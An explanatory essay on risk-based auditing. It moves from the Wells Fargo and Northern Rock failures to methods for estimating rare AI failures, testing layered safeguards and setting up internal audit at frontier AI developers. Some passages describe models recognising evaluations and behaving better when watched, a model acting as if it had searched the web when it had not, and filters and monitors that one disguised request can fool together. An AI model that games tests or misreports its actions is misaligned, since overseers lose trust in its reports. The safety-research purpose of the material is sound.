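Thousands of Wells Fargo employees, under pressure to meet sales targets, opened accounts and moved customers' money without consent, and falsified customers' personal details. The misconduct cost the bank more than $3 billion. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks in the United States, brought charges against David Julian, the chief auditor, and Paul McLinko, who led audits of the bank's retail arm, the Community Bank. The fullest account of their work is the OCC's *Final Decision of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025), which followed a 38-day hearing with more than 3,000 exhibits.

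Both men received warnings early. *Recommended Decision* (McNeil, 2022), written by the judge at the hearing, describes a July 2012 email in which the head of corporate investigations told them that the sales integrity data pointed to "a very negative trend". In January 2013 the same investigator told McLinko's team that this was still his main concern and that he attributed much of it to sales goals. An August 2013 report to McLinko recorded 822 cases in the Community Bank in one quarter, roughly one for every seven branches.

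The Los Angeles Times published articles about the misconduct in October and December 2013. After the first article, Julian raised the problem with the management committee that oversaw risk across the company. In November, investigators suspected 177 bankers of "simulated funding", or moving money to make new accounts look genuine. McLinko received a notice about this but testified that he had not read all of it or passed it on to Julian.

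From January 2014 to the end of 2016, the committee's reports rated sales conduct a high risk and placed it among the bank's top five, except in February 2015, when they rated it medium and ranked it eighth. The ranking therefore identified the right risk, and the bank's policy of auditing high-risk units or processes at least every two years called for the auditors to examine it.

| Year | Warnings and risk rating | Audit work on sales | What the auditors reported |
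|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Rising case numbers and two newspaper articles | Audit of the team that oversaw sales conduct | Retail compliance programme "effective" |
| 2014 | High risk, in the top five | Telephone sales, online sales and incentive pay | Community Bank's risk management "satisfactory" |
| 2015 | Los Angeles sues, and the OCC demands five corrections | Audit of account opening in branches, without sales practices | Audit would cover "account opening and sales practices" |
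| 2016 | High risk, in the top five | No test of branch controls against sales misconduct | Controls over account opening "effective" |

The Comptroller accepted the 2013 audit as sufficient for that year. Over the next three years, the only planned audit that would have covered sales misconduct in the branches was the 2015 audit of account opening. In October 2015, McLinko approved removing sales practices from that audit. The board's audit committee still read in November 2015 and February 2016 that the audit would focus on account opening and sales practices. Julian testified that he did not learn of the change until March 2016.

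The other audits made the coverage look better than it was. Audits of telephone and online sales would have counted as coverage of sales conduct on an assurance map, but the misconduct was in the branches. The 2014 audit of incentive pay did not examine whether the sales goals were reasonable, although investigators had already blamed them.

A high risk rating and an "effective" control rating can both be correct, but only testing the controls can show whether they are. An OCC examiner told the hearing that the auditors rated the Community Bank "effective", the top grade, every year until 2017. For branch sales, they relied largely on what they called business monitoring, which meant reviewing a sales-quality report card and the retail bank's risk council. McLinko testified that this monitoring could not determine whether controls worked. The auditors were therefore presenting management's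 account of its controls as their own assessment.

Julian similarly reassured the board's risk committee in May 2015, shortly after the City of Los Angeles sued the bank, that several audits over the previous 18 months had found nothing systemic. Auditors could not find misconduct in branches they had not tested, so the lack of findings was almost no evidence that the branches were sound.

McLinko was also close to the managers he audited. He wanted the Community Bank's leaders to see his team more as a partner than as an auditor, and he promised them that reports to the board would contain no surprises. The Community Bank's own risk officer made changes to a draft audit report that were kept in the final version. The Comptroller found that McLinko had failed to stay independent.

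### The auditors' defence and the settlements

Julian and McLinko denied doing anything unsafe or reckless. They argued that the OCC should have judged them only by the IIA's standards, which their expert witnesses thought they had met. The Comptroller replied that those standards are a baseline for auditors in general and that auditors at large banks must also meet the OCC's stricter requirements. The IIA's standards would not obviously have helped the two auditors, since those standards also required a risk-based plan.

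Julian argued that business monitoring was appropriate because the bank was changing its controls. This argument has some merit, because a test of a control soon goes out of date if managers are about to replace it. But the Comptroller pointed out that auditors who wait for controls to settle might never test a process that keeps changing, even while it harms customers. The auditors could also have examined the changes. For example, McLinko's team did not audit a project that added steps to capture customers' signatures when they opened accounts.

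Julian also argued that he had no duty to tell the board what it already knew, and that repeating it could obscure more important reports. This resembles the value-of-information argument against auditing a known problem. His argument might have succeeded if the board had known how widespread the misconduct was and that nobody was testing the branch controls. The directors had newspaper stories about fraud, but their chief auditor had assured them that controls were generally effective. An honest report about what the auditors had not tested would have been new to them.

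McLinko's expert placed much of the responsibility on others, saying that senior audit managers below McLinko planned the audits and that Julian, above him, decided what to tell the board. The Comptroller rejected this argument because it would have left the person in charge of auditing the Community Bank responsible for very little.

On 14 January 2025 the Comptroller ordered Julian to pay $7 million and McLinko to pay $1.5 million, up from the $2 million and $500,000 that the OCC first sought in 2020. Both men appealed. McLinko argued that the penalty resulted from evidentiary and procedural errors and came after the legal deadline, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Ex-Wells Fargo Executive Appeals $1.5 Million OCC Penalty* (2025). On 25 April the OCC (2025) announced settlements of $100,000 with Julian and $50,000 with McLinko, about 1.4% and 3.3% of the January penalties. Both also accepted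 personal cease-and-desist orders.

The settlements ended the appeals, so no appeals court ruled on the findings. The agency that brought the charges also decided them, so there is reason to be cautious about its conclusion that the auditors were reckless. The evidence about what the auditors tested is much more reliable, because it comes largely from the bank's documents and the auditors' words. On 12 September 2016, days after the scandal became public, Julian wrote that he would like to say the team had tested for such activity in the Community Bank, but "I don't think we did."

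### Northern Rock: a high-impact bank with light supervision

A different failure occurred at the regulator of the British bank Northern Rock. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), which then supervised British banks, used risk ratings to decide how often to examine each one closely, much as an internal audit team does. After Northern Rock collapsed, the FSA's internal auditors investigated how the regulator had applied that system.

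Northern Rock had become the UK's fifth-largest mortgage lender by relying on short-term loans from other financial institutions instead of customers' deposits, according to a US embassy cable in Scoop's *Uk Financial Services Authority Admits Failings Re Northern*. In August 2007 this funding became unavailable. The bank turned to the Bank of England for emergency support in September, and depositors queued to withdraw their savings. The National Audit Office (2009) records that the government guaranteed up to £51 billion of the bank's liabilities and nationalised it in February 2008.

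The FSA classed Northern Rock as a "high impact" firm, meaning that its collapse would do great damage, but gave it no list of problems to fix, known as a risk mitigation programme (The Independent). *Risk lessons from the FSA* (The CFO, 2008) reports that about 18 months before the run, a review panel placed the bank under the lightest regime and extended the gap between full assessments from two years to three. The supervisory team had proposed two years, but managers chose three, according to *FSA's many failings* (Pollock, 2008). Since the impact rating was high, the panel presumably thought that failure was very unlikely.

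The FSA's internal auditors examined its supervision of the bank from January 2005 to August 2007. The FSA published a summary in March 2008 that listed four main failings:

- Supervisors did not press the bank's managers about the weaknesses of its business model as markets changed.
- The supervisors' own managers did not check the quality of their work closely enough.
- Too few people worked on the bank.
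- The FSA made too little use of the risk information it had.

Supervisors held eight meetings with Northern Rock in those 31 months, and responsibility for the bank passed through three heads of department. The Independent also reports that the FSA did not require supervisors to give the review panels any developed financial analysis. Without that analysis, a panel could not see how much Northern Rock's funding differed from the funding of banks with large deposits.

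After reading the report, the FSA's board confirmed its support for the existing approach to regulation and promised to carry it out better, according to Mondo Visione's *UK's Financial Services Authority moves to enhance supervision*. Some of the failings, such as the infrequent meetings, did come from poor execution. But the missing financial analysis was a fault in the method, because supervisors could follow the rules exactly and still leave the panel without the most important fact about the bank.

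Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, thought that three years between full assessments was far too long, according to Accountancy Age's *FSA to consider Rock lessons*. The supervisory team had proposed two years, but the panel met in February 2006, so the next assessment would still have come in February 2008, five months after the run. Only an annual assessment would have come in time, and it would have helped only if the panel had looked at the bank's funding. The belief that the bank was unlikely to get into trouble probably did more harm than the long interval it led to, because supervisors who expect little trouble have less reason to ask hard questions between assessments.

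Callum McCarthy, the FSA's chairman, told members of Parliament that it had been "nearly impossible" to predict the consequences of the credit crunch. But he also admitted that the FSA's stress tests had left out a general crisis in the credit markets, as *FSA under fire over Northern Rock* reports. A low probability rating can therefore mean either that supervisors judged an event unlikely or that they never considered it, and readers can't tell which from the score.

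### Why the two failures need different remedies

Wells Fargo already rated the risk high, so a better scoring formula would not have helped. The auditors needed to test whether customers had agreed to their accounts, which they could have done by telephoning a random sample of them. If, for example, 2% of new branch accounts lacked the customer's consent, a random sample of 200 would have had a 98% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98). Even a simple rotation that tested sales in the branches once every three years would have done better than the bank's plan from 2014 to 2016.

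Sampling Northern Rock's past transactions would have revealed much less. The bank borrowed successfully until the market closed, so its record looked like evidence of safety. To find the weakness, supervisors had to ask how long the bank could survive if its lenders withdrew at the same time. They could have learned the necessary facts about its funding in 2006, though not when the crisis would come.

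The contrast also shows that more frequent audits do little to reveal the risk of a ruinous event with no precedent unless auditors also change the questions they ask. Frequent audits help when failures leave traces that a competent tester would find, as thousands of false accounts do.

### Hindsight and the missing success stories

Hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once it is known, is a particular problem when judging Northern Rock's supervisors. *FSA moves to enhance supervision in wake of Northern Rock collapse* (Langton, 2008) reports that Sants acknowledged their work had been below an acceptable standard, but said it was impossible to judge whether better supervision would have changed the outcome. The finance professor Varma, reviewing the FSA's summary in *FSA Review of Northern Rock Supervision*, notes that critics can always find fault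 with supervision after the event.

A firm's failure does not show that supervisors were wrong to rate it unlikely to fail. Suppose a regulator supervises 100 large firms and correctly gives each a 1-in-200 chance of failing in any year. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one firm fails within three years is 1 − 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 78%. That firm's rating would look foolish to investigators although it was accurate. They should therefore ask what the supervisors knew when they set the rating and whether they used it. The FSA did badly by that standard because its panel made the decision without a proper analysis of the bank's finances.

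Hindsight is less of a problem in the Wells Fargo case because the investigators' emails and the committee's risk ratings date from before the scandal. Some of the testimony is more vulnerable to it. When Julian agreed in 2018 that his team had not done enough to investigate, he added that this was "based on what I know now".

Both cases also come from a biased sample. If auditors at another bank had discovered false accounts in 2013 and persuaded managers to drop the sales targets, there would have been no scandal and no regulator's decision to read. The Wells Fargo records also don't show how many other banks replaced tests with monitoring without harm. The two cases show ways risk-based planning can fail, but not how often it fails or whether it fails more often than rotation.

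Investigators can reduce this problem by including organisations that did not fail. According to Accountancy Age, the FSA's head of internal audit planned to present comparisons with other high-impact firms alongside the findings on Northern Rock. If supervisors had met healthy firms just as rarely, the small number of meetings would be a weaker explanation for the collapse. When an internal audit team finds a serious control failure before any loss occurs, it can also record how the unit ranked at the time and why the auditors chose to look there.

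## Estimating residual risk for AI failures that are rare and severe

Northern Rock's supervisors could infer little from its good record about a crisis that had never happened. Frontier AI developers have the same difficulty with their models' worst failures. For example, the risk that someone uses a model to prepare a biological attack depends on how often people make serious attempts and how often the developer's controls fail to stop them. The developer can infer little about the number of attempts from past events, because few or none are known. It can test its controls, but only under conditions that its staff have thought of, so a filter that blocks 99% of known tricks might block none of the attempts that use a new one.

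### What a clean test record can prove

Suppose a model fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and that the uses are independent. The chance of n tests without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that is still plausible after a clean record, testers commonly set that chance at 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

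p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a model passes n tests without a failure, a developer can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 10,000 clean tests, that limit is 3 in 10,000. If people use the model 100 million times a day, it could still fail up to 30,000 times a day. The true number may be zero, but the tests can't show that. To bring the limit down to one in a billion, the developer would need about 3 billion clean tests, and even then the model could fail once every ten days.

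Even a large number of error-free tests can't rule out rare failures. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), some language models made no errors on certain types of templated question, but their failure rates could still have been as high as 5.3 in a million. At 100 million uses a day, that rate would produce 530 failures a day.

Someone also has to decide what counts as a failure and check every answer for it. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies failure rates by the number of uses to predict incidents. It collected 9,000 answers from each model. One model produced gibberish in 6.1% of its answers, while another almost never produced any but failed to refuse 14.1% of the time. How the models compare therefore depends on whether gibberish counts as a failure. With billions of tests, software has to do the checking.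 If it misses half of all failures, the upper limit on p doubles. If it raises a false alarm once in 100,000 answers, 3 billion tests produce 30,000 alarms for people to review.

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered flight software that may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour missions. Testers would wait more than a million years on average to see one failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000.

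Butler and Finelli also examined whether programmers could extrapolate from their progress in removing bugs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, also considered other evidence, such as good engineering practice, and concluded that combining several kinds of evidence helps, but not enough to establish such extreme reliability. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 also accepts that testing can hardly demonstrate reliability this high.

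AI developers can test faster than aircraft engineers, because they can run thousands of copies of a chatbot at once and get each answer in seconds. They lose much of this advantage when a model works alone on long tasks. A million copies would need about 58 years to complete three billion trials of a week-long task.

### Estimating rare outputs with fewer tests

Testers can reach further by making failures more common in the test than in real use and then correcting for the difference. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Suppose only one request in a million is of a certain unusual type, and testers make half of their 2,000 tests of that type. Five of those 1,000 tests fail. The testers used the unusual type 500,000 times as often as real users do, so each failure counts as only 1/500,000 of a failure:

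(5 ÷ 500,000) ÷ 2,000 = 5 in a billion

Ordinary random testing would have required about 200 million tests to produce one failure on average. But the estimate is right only if the unusual type makes up one request in a million and the model never fails on other requests.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested this idea where they could check the answer. They estimated how often three tiny language models, given eight kinds of random text, would choose a particular next token (a word or piece of a word). The tokens they tested had probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They measured the true probabilities with about 4.3 billion random samples, but allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs of the model.

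They tried two kinds of importance sampling, which search for texts that trigger the rare token, and other methods that need no such text. The best of these other methods records the model's internal activity on ordinary texts, splits each record into two parts, and recombines parts from different texts. This turns n real observations into n² artificial ones, but assumes that the two parts are independent. All the methods did better than random sampling, and importance sampling did best.

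That ranking depended partly on how Wu and Hilton scored the methods. Importance sampling often found no trigger for the rarest tokens and returned an estimate of zero. Their score could not handle zeros, so they adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't have. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison with a score that accepts zeros and added a method that approaches the rare event in stages. For example, if one in ten of the remaining cases passes each stage, nine stages reach an event with a probability of one in a billion, and no stage has to find anything rarer than one in ten.

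The staged method was generally the most accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted for much more, the recombination method performed best because it tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu suggest that auditors of catastrophic risk may prefer the method that tends to overestimate. An estimate of zero is the most dangerous error, since a board could easily read "we found no trigger" as "this can't happen".

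Later work applies these ideas to complete answers from larger models. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse such requests. For each request, they took each model's single most likely answer, then sampled 10,000 answers.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 tries |
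|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of this increase may come from errors by the software that judged the answers. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests even if the model never failed. The large differences between models suggest that these errors do not explain most of the result, but auditors should still read a sample of the flagged answers.

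Angell and colleagues avoided drawing 10,000 answers each time by altering the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, then correcting for the change. This gave similar estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also found that harmless-looking changes in wording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one request is a poor guide to the risk from its paraphrases. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples from the unaltered model and repeatedly shifts effort to unfinished answers that seem to be heading towards the rare event.

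All these methods require the developer to define the failure and describe the inputs first. They can help the developer estimate how often a known kind of dangerous answer gets through, but they can't estimate the probability of a kind of failure that nobody has described.

### Forecasting from near misses

A count of failures leaves out the information in near misses, where a model almost fails. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the probability that each test request produces a harmful answer, even if the model's answer in the test was harmless. They then extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities to estimate the highest one in a much larger set of requests.

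In their method, when the number of requests grows tenfold, the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by a constant factor. Here is an invented example in which that factor is 0.75:

| Number of requests | Highest chance of a harmful answer to any one request |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 10^−8, or 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 (measured) | 10^−6, or 1 in a million |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 10^−4.5, or about 1 in 32,000 |
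| 100,000 (forecast) | 10^−3.4, or about 1 in 2,400 |

A tester would probably see no harmful answers among the first 1,000 requests, but the trend would give a clear warning.

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For most tests they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large.

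The tests covered forecasts at most three orders of magnitude beyond the evaluation, and the test requests and later requests came from the same source. Real users may behave differently, especially if they adapt their attacks to the model. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) show in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that the method can fail even without such a change. They took real user messages that a public dataset marks as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested.

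One reason for such errors is that a small sample may contain no examples of the most dangerous kind of request. In one of the paper's experiments, optimised attacks made up 0.32% of requests. An evaluation set of 44 requests usually contained none, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. A sample of 44 ordinary requests could therefore show a neat trend that had nothing to do with the attacks.

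Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until its failures follow the trend. This reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold in the experiment where the model had to keep a password secret under optimised attacks, and about threefold on the toxic messages. But when they left out a safeguard in the password experiment, the forecasts improved while the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. A developer that trains on the auditors' measure can also make it less informative, so auditors should keep some tests out of training.

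Another approach uses real conversations instead of invented tests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI takes conversations that users had with an earlier model, removes identifying details, and has the new model write the next reply. Software then counts 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies. The counts provide a forecast, which OpenAI can compare with what happens after release.

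When the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 84% of the time. Most predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for how often it would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and there were 35.2. The simulation also did not beat assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, partly because many rates hardly changed.

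Deployment simulation is useful for common failures, and auditors can easily check its forecasts, but it is much weaker for rare disasters. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing it at least once would be 1 − (1 − 10^−7)^1,000,000, or about 10%.

### Models that recognise a test

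The rule of three assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Unlike a temperature probe, a language model can often detect that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own earlier work as tests or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records in every group of conventional tests as tests, but it also gave that label to 5.4% of real conversations. Obvious clues, such as exam-style questions, seemed to reveal most of the tests. The model labelled simulated conversations as tests about as often as real ones.

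A model that can recognise a test when asked may not notice one while working, and noticing doesn't always change its behaviour. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes where its reasoning mentioned a possible test and in 39% of the others. But the tasks that aroused suspicion may have differed in other ways, and awareness did not seem to affect outcomes systematically. In one episode, the model concluded that it was probably in a test where the right answer might be to refuse, then carried out the dangerous instruction.

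Other evidence is mixed too. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models took covert actions, but also work on open models in which such changes had little or no effect on answers. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which studied 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured.

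Suppose a model suspects a test in 99% of 10,000 trials and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 100 trials show how it behaves in real use, so the upper limit on its failure rate is 3 ÷ 100, or 3%, instead of 0.03%. More tests of the same kind wouldn't remove the problem, because they would give the model the same clues. The developer would have to make the tests more realistic or monitor real use. The effect is probably much smaller for most models, but auditors can't assume this for the failures that matter most, because a model that meant to cause harm would have a reason to behave well when watched.

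### Ranking controls by what their loss would do

Probabilistic risk assessment breaks a disaster into steps and estimates the probability of each. Engineers developed it for industries such as nuclear power and aerospace, where they could not wait for accidents to supply the data. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to general-purpose AI. It criticises current methods for relying on selective tests and undocumented assumptions about which risks matter. Its workbook guides assessors through the ways an AI system could cause harm and combines the estimates in a report card.

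The steps are often easier to estimate than the disaster. Suppose a developer expects one serious attempt at misuse every ten years. A filter should block the request, a monitoring system should detect it if the filter fails, and a response team should intervene before any harm occurs. The filter fails 1% of the time, monitoring 10% and the response team 20%. If these failures are independent, the yearly risk of a disaster is:

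0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.00002, or one in 50,000

The developer can test whether a filter fails only once in 100 attempts, but nobody could confirm the overall risk estimate by waiting for disasters. The rate of serious attempts is still a guess. By the rule of three, three years without a serious attempt would be compatible with a rate of up to one a year, which would make the risk ten times as high as estimated.

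Nuclear engineers rank safety equipment by its risk achievement worth, which is the risk if a component stopped working divided by the current risk. Without the filter, the risk would be 0.1 × 1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.002, or 100 times the current risk. Losing monitoring would multiply the risk by 10, and losing the response team would multiply it by 5. The attempt rate cancels out of these ratios, so even a very poor guess about how often people will try doesn't change the ranking.

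The ratio measures how much the risk depends on a control, much like the gap between inherent and residual risk. Auditors still have to consider how likely the control is to be broken. A 1% chance that the filter has silently stopped working adds 0.01 × 0.00198, or about 0.00002, to the average yearly risk. A 20% chance that monitoring has stopped adds 0.2 × 0.00018, or about 0.00004. Auditors should therefore check monitoring first in this case, even though the filter has the higher ratio.

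The calculation also assumes that the controls fail independently, which may be its weakest part. The filter and the monitoring system might use the same underlying model, so that one cleverly disguised request deceives both. They might also both stop when one server fails. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance that a shared cause defeats both during an attempt. This adds:

0.1 × 0.005 × 0.2 = 0.0001

The total rises to 0.00012, six times the original figure, and the ranking of the controls changes too.

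| Control lost | Yearly risk if failures are independent | Yearly risk with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00002 | 0.00012 |
| Filter | 0.002 (×100) | 0.0021 (×17) |
| Monitoring | 0.0002 (×10) | 0.0003 (×2.5) |
| Response team | 0.0001 (×5) | 0.0006 (×5) |

Monitoring now ranks below the response team because it tends to fail when the filter does, which is when the developer needs it. If auditors think there is a 50% chance that the shared cause exists, it adds an average of 0.00005 to the risk, more than their doubts about the filter or monitoring add. They should therefore audit the independence assumption first. An audit plan organised by control might never include this assumption, because no single team is responsible for it.

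Butler and Finelli made the same objection to building flight software in several separately written versions. Such a system is extremely reliable if the versions fail independently, but no feasible experiment can show that they do at the level of reliability flight software requires. The AI developer's controls fail often enough to test for independence. Auditors could collect attempts that got past the filter and check how many monitoring also missed. If the failures are independent, monitoring should miss about 10%, or 5 of 50 attempts. With the shared cause, it would miss about 40%, or 20 of 50. The filter fails on about 1.5% of attempts once the shared cause is included, so auditors would need some 3,300 simulated attempts to collect 50. This test would reveal kinds of requests that both controls fail to detect, but it would not reveal that the controls share a server. Auditors would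 have to look for that in the system's design.

### When the assessment itself may be wrong

A shared cause is one of many things that a risk assessment can leave out. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that for very small probabilities, the chance of such a mistake can matter more than the calculated risk. An assessment gives the probability of a disaster if its argument is sound. The overall probability is:

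P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report gives the risk of disaster as one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster in that case, the overall risk is just over one in a million, almost all of it from the possible flaw. Allowing for a possible flaw hardly matters for ordinary risks, where it might change 10% to 10.001%.

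Ord and colleagues collect evidence that flaws are common. A statistical estimate suggests that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Hospital staff get the dose wrong for about 1% to 2% of the drugs they give, even though lives depend on it. In 1954, American scientists expected a nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because their model left out a reaction.

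The main example is the fear that particle colliders could destroy the Earth. An influential safety analysis put one such risk at less than 2 in a billion for each year that a collider in New York State operated. The analysis had about 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error in each would give a 0.3% chance that it was flawed. It did contain a flaw, because it treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety even though nobody would be around to observe the alternative. Two researchers noticed this only after the collider had run for five years. Their corrected estimate was even lower, at less than one in a trillion a year, so the flaw turned out to be harmless. A physicist later mentioned a probability below 10^−40 for a disaster at the newer Large Hadron Collider, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), but no human argument is reliable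 enough to justify that much confidence.

Software engineers have a similar concern. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) want experts to state formally how confident they are in a reliability claim. If an expert is 99.9% sure that a system fails less than once in a billion uses, the most cautious assumption is that the system always fails if the expert is wrong. The claim then guarantees only that the probability of failure per use is no more than about one in a thousand.

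One objection to Ord and colleagues is that a mistaken risk estimate could be too high as well as too low. They reply that an estimate of one in a billion can be too high by at most one in a billion, but too low by far more. Another objection is that their argument would rule out every action, since nobody can fully exclude the chance that dropping a pencil will end the world. They answer that not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, because no plausible mechanism makes either choice more dangerous. They also admit that their own argument could be wrong, but even with a 90% chance that it is, the one-in-a-billion estimate would rise to about one in 10 million.

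A more serious difficulty is that nobody knows how likely the disaster is if the assessment is flawed. Ord and colleagues chose one in a thousand as an illustration. With one in 10 million instead, the overall risk would be 1.1 in a billion, almost the same as the report's figure. A flawed safety argument is not evidence of danger, so it leaves readers with the probability they had reason to assign before reading it, which is very low for some imagined disasters. The formula is therefore more useful for showing that an estimate is falsely precise than for producing a more accurate one.

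*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers a related worry, known as Pascal's mugging, that anyone could demand action by claiming a tiny chance of an enormous harm. It replies that the probabilities people claim for AI disasters are far from tiny. That reply is fair, although claimed probabilities can be wrong. The one-in-50,000 risk in the developer's register is also far higher than the one-in-a-billion risks of failure that aircraft engineers already try to prevent.

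Suppose auditors see a 5% chance that the developer's assessment is seriously flawed, and think the yearly risk would be one in 200 if it is. The overall risk is:

0.95 × 0.00002 + 0.05 × 0.005 ≈ 0.00027

This is more than 13 times the recorded figure. Refining the filter's failure rate would hardly change it, but a second assessment could change it a lot. If another team reaches the same figure and its mistakes are independent of the first team's, the chance that both assessments are flawed is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, and the overall risk falls to about 0.00003. Two teams that use the same data, threat model and test results will tend to make the same mistakes, so the second team should start from different evidence and try to prove the first one wrong.

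## Audit plans for companies that build frontier AI

A developer that wants a second team to challenge its risk assessment has to decide who appoints that team and who receives its conclusions. If the people who wrote the assessment choose the reviewers, they may well pick ones who think as they do. Companies in other industries often give the job of challenging risk assessments to an internal audit team, which chooses what to audit and reports to the board.

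### The case for an internal audit team

Schuett wants frontier AI developers to do the same. Auditors could look for weaknesses in how a company tests its models. The company might never test for a dangerous capability, or its laboratory results might not predict how the models behave in real use. Auditors could look for missing tests by comparing the company's list with the tests other developers run. They could check how far the results generalise by trying to predict later results from an early batch. They could also hire outsiders to attack the company's computer systems.

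Schuett also expects internal audit to keep boards better informed. Developers have safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards a model needs before the company may continue. In the versions that Schuett describes, Anthropic's board has to approve changes to the framework, and OpenAI's board can overrule management. Directors can't use such powers well if executives are their only source of information. When OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, they reportedly felt that Altman had withheld important information. Schuett doesn't claim that auditors would have changed what happened.

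An internal audit team could also be a contact point for whistleblowers. For example, an engineer might think a model shows early signs of seeking power, while the research lead wants to release it anyway. The engineer could report the concern to the auditors, who don't answer to the research lead, and the sensitive details would stay inside the company.

The evidence for these benefits comes from other industries, and nobody has measured the effect at an AI developer. Schuett cites studies that link internal audit to stronger controls, less fraud and better financial results, but companies that pay for good auditors may also be better run in other ways.

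Schuett concedes three limits of internal auditing, including the danger that management captures the auditors and the delays that audits can cause. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and auditors who found flaws in that work might have delayed the release by further weeks or months. Schuett thinks such delays can be in a company's interest, noting that Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration.

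The other limit is that the quality of the audits depends on who does them, and few candidates know both AI and internal auditing. Schuett suggests training some auditors in AI and some AI governance experts in auditing. How serious the shortage is depends on what the team audits.

### What to audit, and how long the findings last

Schuett did not specify what the auditors would do from day to day. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) try to specify this in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, which divides audits into three levels.

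| Level | What auditors check | How fast findings go stale | Cost | Friction with releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Tests for dangerous capabilities, and filters that block harmful answers | Fast | High | High |
| System | Access controls, logs, monitoring, response to incidents | Moderately fast | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Who decides on a release, and what the board learns | Slowly | Low | Low |

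Findings about a model become outdated quickly because people keep inventing new ways to get around its safeguards. Findings about systems, such as logs and access rights, last longer because companies change these less often, and they change governance, such as decision-making rules, less often still. Suppose findings about models have a half-life of four months, those about systems one year, and those about governance three years. A year after the audit, 12.5% of the model findings, 50% of the system findings and 79% of the governance findings would still hold.

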